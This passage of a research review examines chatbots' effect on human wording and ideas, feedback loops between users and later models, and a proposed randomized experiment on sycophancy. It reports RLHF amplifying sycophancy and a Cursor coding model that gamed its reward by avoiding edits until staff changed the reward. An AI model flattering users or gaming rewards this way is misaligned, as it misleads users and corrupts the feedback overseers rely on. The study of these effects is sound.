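Most of the extra similarity disappeared once students no longer had ChatGPT. The remaining gap is small compared with the daily variation in the group that never used it, where similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, perhaps because some objects suggest more obvious uses than others. Liu and colleagues report that the remaining gaps are statistically significant, but similarity scores compare each answer with many others, so a few students with similar ideas can affect many comparisons. They also measured how widely the ideas spread on a map of meanings, and found narrowing on day 30 but not on day 7. The experiment justifies a larger one, but it doesn't establish that people's ideas stay more similar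 after they stop using ChatGPT.

Studies of published or submitted text can be far larger, but they cannot test how people write without the assistant. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, from Reddit stories to political speeches. Variety in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT came out and continued to decline as people used language models more. If ChatGPT caused the initial drop, it was probably because people were using it to write, since new habits should take time to form.

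The result also depends on what researchers mean by uniformity. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, found that across the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants, words became more varied after ChatGPT's release but ideas became less varied. The applicants were different people each year, and many of the later ones could have used AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) measured six features of essays' structure and found that AI help made some more uniform and others more varied. Giving the same model a more specific prompt changed its effect on depth of argument from less variety to more.

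The way people use an assistant probably also matters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which essays by people who relied heavily on AI formed a tight cluster, while essays by people who only consulted it were closer to unaided writing. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were not significantly less satisfied with them. A company that asked only about satisfaction would therefore have missed both complaints.

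### What this says about heavy users

None of the large speech studies recorded how much any speaker used AI, so they cannot show whether heavy users changed more than others. The 44% rise in "delve" among podcasters could mean that every podcaster used the word 44% more often. If a tenth of podcasters are heavy users, it could also mean that those users said it 5.4 times as often as before while everyone else stayed the same. Heavy users, who are most familiar with chatbot wording, could even have been avoiding the word already while others picked it up from articles and colleagues.

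Chatbot wording could plausibly spread to people who don't use chatbots. Yakura and colleagues simulate one source that talks to many people and never changes its wording, and its preferred word also reaches people who have no contact with it. They assume that people copy each other, so the simulation shows only that this spread is possible. If it is common, comparing users with non-users would underestimate the total effect of chatbots, because non-users would have changed too.

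The evidence on individual heavy users is mostly anecdotal. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) quotes professionals who hear chatbot phrases in their own speech. They may be right, but people who have read about AI words are also more likely to notice themselves using them.

Anderson and colleagues recommend a study that would resolve the question by following individual speakers, recording their contact with AI text and tracking their word choice over time. The study should sample ordinary conversation, because people phrase things differently for a chatbot, and the settled wording that Zhu and colleagues found in WildChat prompts may not carry over to speech. It would be better still to randomly assign people to versions of an assistant with different characteristic words. The evidence would be convincing if each group had picked up its own version's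 words after three months and still used them a month after they stopped using the assistant.

### Is human language still an independent reference?

Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety with each generation. Researchers have regarded fresh human language as a partial safeguard because it adds material that no model produced. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent safeguard, since people now repeat models' wording.

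Strictly speaking, if ChatGPT's release changed even a few of the words that people say aloud, later human speech is not fully independent of it. It is more useful to ask how much independence remains, and the evidence covers only a narrow part of language. "Delve" went from about 3 to 4 uses per million words in Anderson's podcasts. At 9,000 words an hour, that is from once in 38 hours of talk to once in 26. Yakura and colleagues also found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT underuses, so people seem to have added some of the words it overuses without dropping their own.

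The history of "delve" also doesn't look like a self-reinforcing loop. Its use rose, people noticed and began avoiding it, and OpenAI's newer models stopped favouring it. Less noticeable words may not decline in the same way. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected after use of "delve" had fallen.

Machine-written text threatens the safeguard much more than changes in people's own wording do. Suppose a fifth of new documents come from a model that uses some word ten times as often as people once did. That alone makes the word 2.8 times as common as before. If people have also raised their own use by 44%, it becomes 3.15 times as common, so the change in people accounts for only about a sixth of the increase. These proportions are invented, but Holzwarth's estimates suggest that far more than a fifth of biomedical papers are now written with AI help.

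Developers also still have the text people wrote before November 2022. It can't reflect ChatGPT's influence, but it becomes less useful as the world changes.

Changes in users could also affect later models through ratings. Anderson and colleagues cite an argument that models overuse certain words because they are trained on human preferences. If that is right, paid raters' choices helped put "delve" into the models. If users now find the word irritating, they may give lower ratings to replies that contain it, which would push the next model away from it. The podcast studies did not measure ratings, so they cannot show whether people's taste in replies changed along with their speech.

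## Testing whether changed users alter the next model

If people chose agreeable replies more often after using a company's assistant for a year, that would not show that the assistant had biased its own training data. News coverage or a rival product might have caused the change, or the company might have trained on few of their ratings.

A model can also become more agreeable when its users haven't changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback mathematically. Roughly, if replies that endorse the user's belief get higher predicted rewards on average than other replies, training makes endorsement more common. A constant bias in the raters is enough to create that difference in rewards.

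A full test needs one experiment that varies the assistant and measures how its users change, then a second that trains models on what those users produce.

### Two versions for eight weeks

The experiment with users could work as follows:

1. Build two equally capable versions of a model, one of which agrees with users more readily.
2. Show participants stored pairs of replies, one agreeable and one franker, and ask which they prefer.
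3. Randomly assign each person one version to use for eight weeks.
4. Ask everyone to judge the same pairs again.
5. Give everyone the same version for a few more weeks, and collect their own requests and ratings.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Version used | Chose the agreeable reply at the start | After eight weeks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franker | 54% | 55% | +1 |
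| More agreeable | 54% | 61% | +7 |

The effect is the difference between the two changes:

$$(61-54)-(55-54)=6\text{ points}$$

The 54% at the start is a static bias. The 1-point rise in the franker group could come from a news story or from having seen the pairs before. Repeated use alone can also change people, as Akbulut and colleagues found in their five-day trial. Without the franker group, researchers would attribute all 7 points to the agreeable version.

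The 6 points are the difference between the two versions. Some of that difference could come from the franker version making people less fond of agreement, so a third group using the company's current model would be useful.

Six points could matter a lot in training. Many reward models, including the one Nie and colleagues built for Meta's chat characters, use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference between two replies' scores into a probability of choosing one of them:

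$$P(\text{agreeable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_F)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_F$ are the scores of the agreeable and franker replies. If people choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, the difference $r_A - r_F$ is 0.20. At 61% it is 0.45, more than twice as large. The effect on the model still depends on the other reward signals.

### Why the experiment needs shared replies and users' own requests

A better model can look worse because its users send it more difficult requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent. It also succeeds with 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the other model. Users who get an excellent draft send a difficult request next, while those who get an only usable one send another routine request.

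In each group, 90 users continue. Of these, 80 make a difficult request of the better model, but only 10 do so of the weaker one. The better model then succeeds 72% of the time and the weaker one 83%, so an A/B test that counted usable drafts would favour the weaker model.

Li shows that such a test combines the difference between the models on the same requests with the effect of users sending different requests. The eight-week experiment uses the stored pairs to measure whether people's tastes changed, and their own requests to measure whether they now ask for different things. Ratings from ordinary use would mix changes in taste with changes in requests.

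### Dropout, contact between groups and consent

Unequal dropout could badly distort the result. Suppose everyone in the franker group stays, but 10% of the agreeable group leave because flattery annoys them. Had they stayed, they would have become 20 points less likely to choose the agreeable reply. Those who remain show the 7-point rise, but the change for the whole group would be 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3 points, so the effect would be 3.3 points instead of 6.

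Researchers should therefore pay participants to judge the final pairs even if they have stopped using the assistant. They should report the effect on everyone they assigned, to measure the effect on taste. They should separately report the ratings from people still using the assistant, because those are the ratings the company would collect.

Contact between the groups usually makes an effect look smaller. Participants may show each other replies or copy a colleague's way of prompting. Li assumes that users don't influence one another, but acknowledges that this assumption can fail. Assigning whole households or workplaces to one version would help, but people who work together tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 10 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' changes, the study would need 1.45 times as many people (1 + 9 × 0.05). Participants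 may also use other assistants, which would dilute the difference between the versions.

Informed consent is difficult because people who know they have the flattering version may watch for flattery. Researchers could tell everyone beforehand that some versions may agree too readily, then reveal who had which one at the end. Kirk and colleagues set a good example for safeguards. Their participants gave informed consent, could end any conversation with a button for reporting harm, and received weekly debriefs and a full explanation at the end. People used the button only for technical problems. A company that quietly gave ordinary users a deliberately flattering model for eight weeks would expose people who had never agreed to it, including some in a crisis.

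### How many people it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, each group needs roughly

$$n=2\sigma^2\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual changes. The table assumes that people change about a third of their choices at random, as in the small retest study of reply preferences. For 20 pairs, it also assumes that people's real changes vary with a standard deviation of 15 points.

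| Pairs each person judges | Effect to detect | People who must finish, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 1,400 |
| 20 | 6 points | 170 |
| 20 | 2 points | 1,500 |

A university team could therefore detect a 6-point effect, but detecting a 2-point effect would take a trial larger than Kirk's. Detecting changes in people's own requests would probably take more participants, because one unusual reply can change the rest of a conversation.

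### Training on each group's data

The researchers would next train two copies of the same model, one on each group's data, using the same number of ratings for each. They would repeat each training run several times, because two runs on identical data can produce different models. They would then compare the trained models' replies to a fixed set of prompts.

Conversations from the eight weeks would be the wrong training data because the agreeable group saw more agreeable replies. A model trained on those conversations could become more agreeable even if nobody's taste had changed. The judgments of stored pairs avoid this problem, as do most of the requests people send once everyone has the same version.

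Models can follow a change in users when the change is clear. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training small models on how users respond to the models' replies, without any ratings. When the researchers reversed a user's preference, the model soon reversed what it had learned. Another model learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. But the researchers chose these preferences, which were much more distinct than a drift from 55% to 61%.

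No published study seems to have followed real users through the whole process, from AI use changing them to their changed feedback altering the next model. Nie and colleagues' work on Meta's chat characters comes closest. They tested each public version for seven days on randomly chosen users, typically giving 10% of traffic the new model and 10% the old one. Seven of the eight versions increased use, by up to 19.4% among people who used the characters at all.

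They also trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first got 10.6% more use among active users. This is good evidence that training on newer conversations changes the next model. But each prompt contained the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own replies, so the newer prompts would have suited the model better even if users had stayed the same. The tests measured how much people used the characters, and a week is too short to see slow changes in taste.

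Staff can also interrupt such a loop. When emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and later versions used fewer emoji.

Theory gives some reason to doubt that a feedback loop between users and models would run out of control. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users pick their favourite of several outputs, the model retrains on those picks, and users' preferences move towards the new model. But *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a relatively small amount of real data can stabilize repeated training on a model's own output. If a tenth of each new training set is fixed human text and the rest comes from the previous model, only 35% of an initial distortion remains after ten rounds. The human text would protect less if people picked up the model's wording or tastes, because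 it would then drift too.

### Shifts in real prompts

The most detailed measurement of changing requests is the WildChat study by Seegmiller and Preum, published in April 2026. They built 192 settings, each pairing the data used to train a model with prompts from a later period, another group of users or another place. They measured similarity mainly with MAUVE, a score that compares how meanings are distributed in two collections of text. Similar collections score close to 1, and random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

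To see whether the shifts mattered, they trained small open models on the original data and comparison models on data from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which models gave better answers.

| What differed | Settings | Similarity | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

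The study's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of comparisons lost across all three rows, not a 73% drop in quality. The loss was modest for time, the most relevant row, where models with older data still won 46% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

Even this may overstate the effect of changing prompts. The models learned from OpenAI's answers as well as users' prompts, and WildChat added stronger OpenAI models over the year. The rival models may have won partly because they learned from better answers.

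The study can't separate shift caused by the assistant from shift caused by other things, such as the arrival of new users. In one of its examples of a later prompt, the user asks for descriptions to feed into Midjourney, an image generator, so the request evidently arose from using a different product. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts and found later ones longer and more specific, which could reflect learning, but they present this analysis as exploratory. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat and Copilot users often changed in different ways, so the size of the shift may not be the same for other assistants.

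*The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses the dates on which WildChat switched to new GPT versions to look for evidence of a causal effect. It measures the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages and checks whether the trend changed abruptly at each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches that could be tested. Among the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

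The paper assumes that each new version learned from newer user data. Even if that is true, a bend would show only that a new model affected what people wrote, which its abilities or style could do without any feedback loop. The researchers call the evidence early-stage.

### Why newer models seem warmer

Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, the trait they varied in their trial. Each model answered 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

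A feedback loop could produce this trend if people grew attached to warm assistants and rewarded warmth more, leading developers to train warmer ones. But a constant liking for warmth would also produce it if developers kept training harder on that preference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why models are so social. Developers may also want warm products, and major developers now let users choose between friendly and professional tones. The trend could also reflect which models were studied, if the later ones came from companies that had always preferred a warmer style.

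Their own trial fits poorly with an explanation based on changing tastes. Warmth lost much of its appeal over the month, so ratings from long-term users should have pushed models towards less warmth, unless attachment brought people back often enough to outweigh that effect.

Comparing developers would help. If models from companies without a chat product had become warmer just as fast, user feedback would be a less likely cause, though those companies may have trained on other companies' outputs.

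### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about which conversations and ratings they may use for training, but those rules don't show which ones the companies used to train a particular model or how heavily each was weighted. Meta and Cursor have described their processes in more detail, and both accounts show why a change in users may not directly affect a model.

Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of the data and drew at least 10% of samples from the start of a conversation. They adjusted the mix of languages, purposes and conversation lengths to match either real traffic or preset targets. With a preset target, personal requests could double in real traffic without becoming more common in the training data.

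User reactions affect training much more directly at Cursor. In a live test, Jackson and colleagues found that retraining on these reactions cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. But the coding model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed edits were falling and changed the reward. User reactions can therefore shift because a model avoids situations that lead to bad ones, even if users judge its work as before. Cursor's speed also complicates the eight-week experiment, because with an update every five hours, participants kept on a fixed version could miss nearly 270 updates.

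Outsiders would need several kinds of information to trace a change in users through to a model:

| Information needed | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which version each user had, and whether the company assigned it at random | Summary results of some A/B tests |
| Ratings linked to the same anonymous person over time | Mostly monthly or overall totals |
| Dates and sampling rules for the user data in each model | Meta's general rules, but not the data |
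| The weight of user ratings in training | Some details from Meta, but not the weights for ChatGPT or Claude |
| Matching models trained with and without recent user data | Meta's comparison of newer and older prompts |

Companies could share much of this as totals, without releasing conversations. Outsiders could also run a smaller version of the experiment. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, so researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different styles without the company's help. They could then train open models on each group's judgments, though such judgments might affect a commercial assistant much less because it has many other reward signals.
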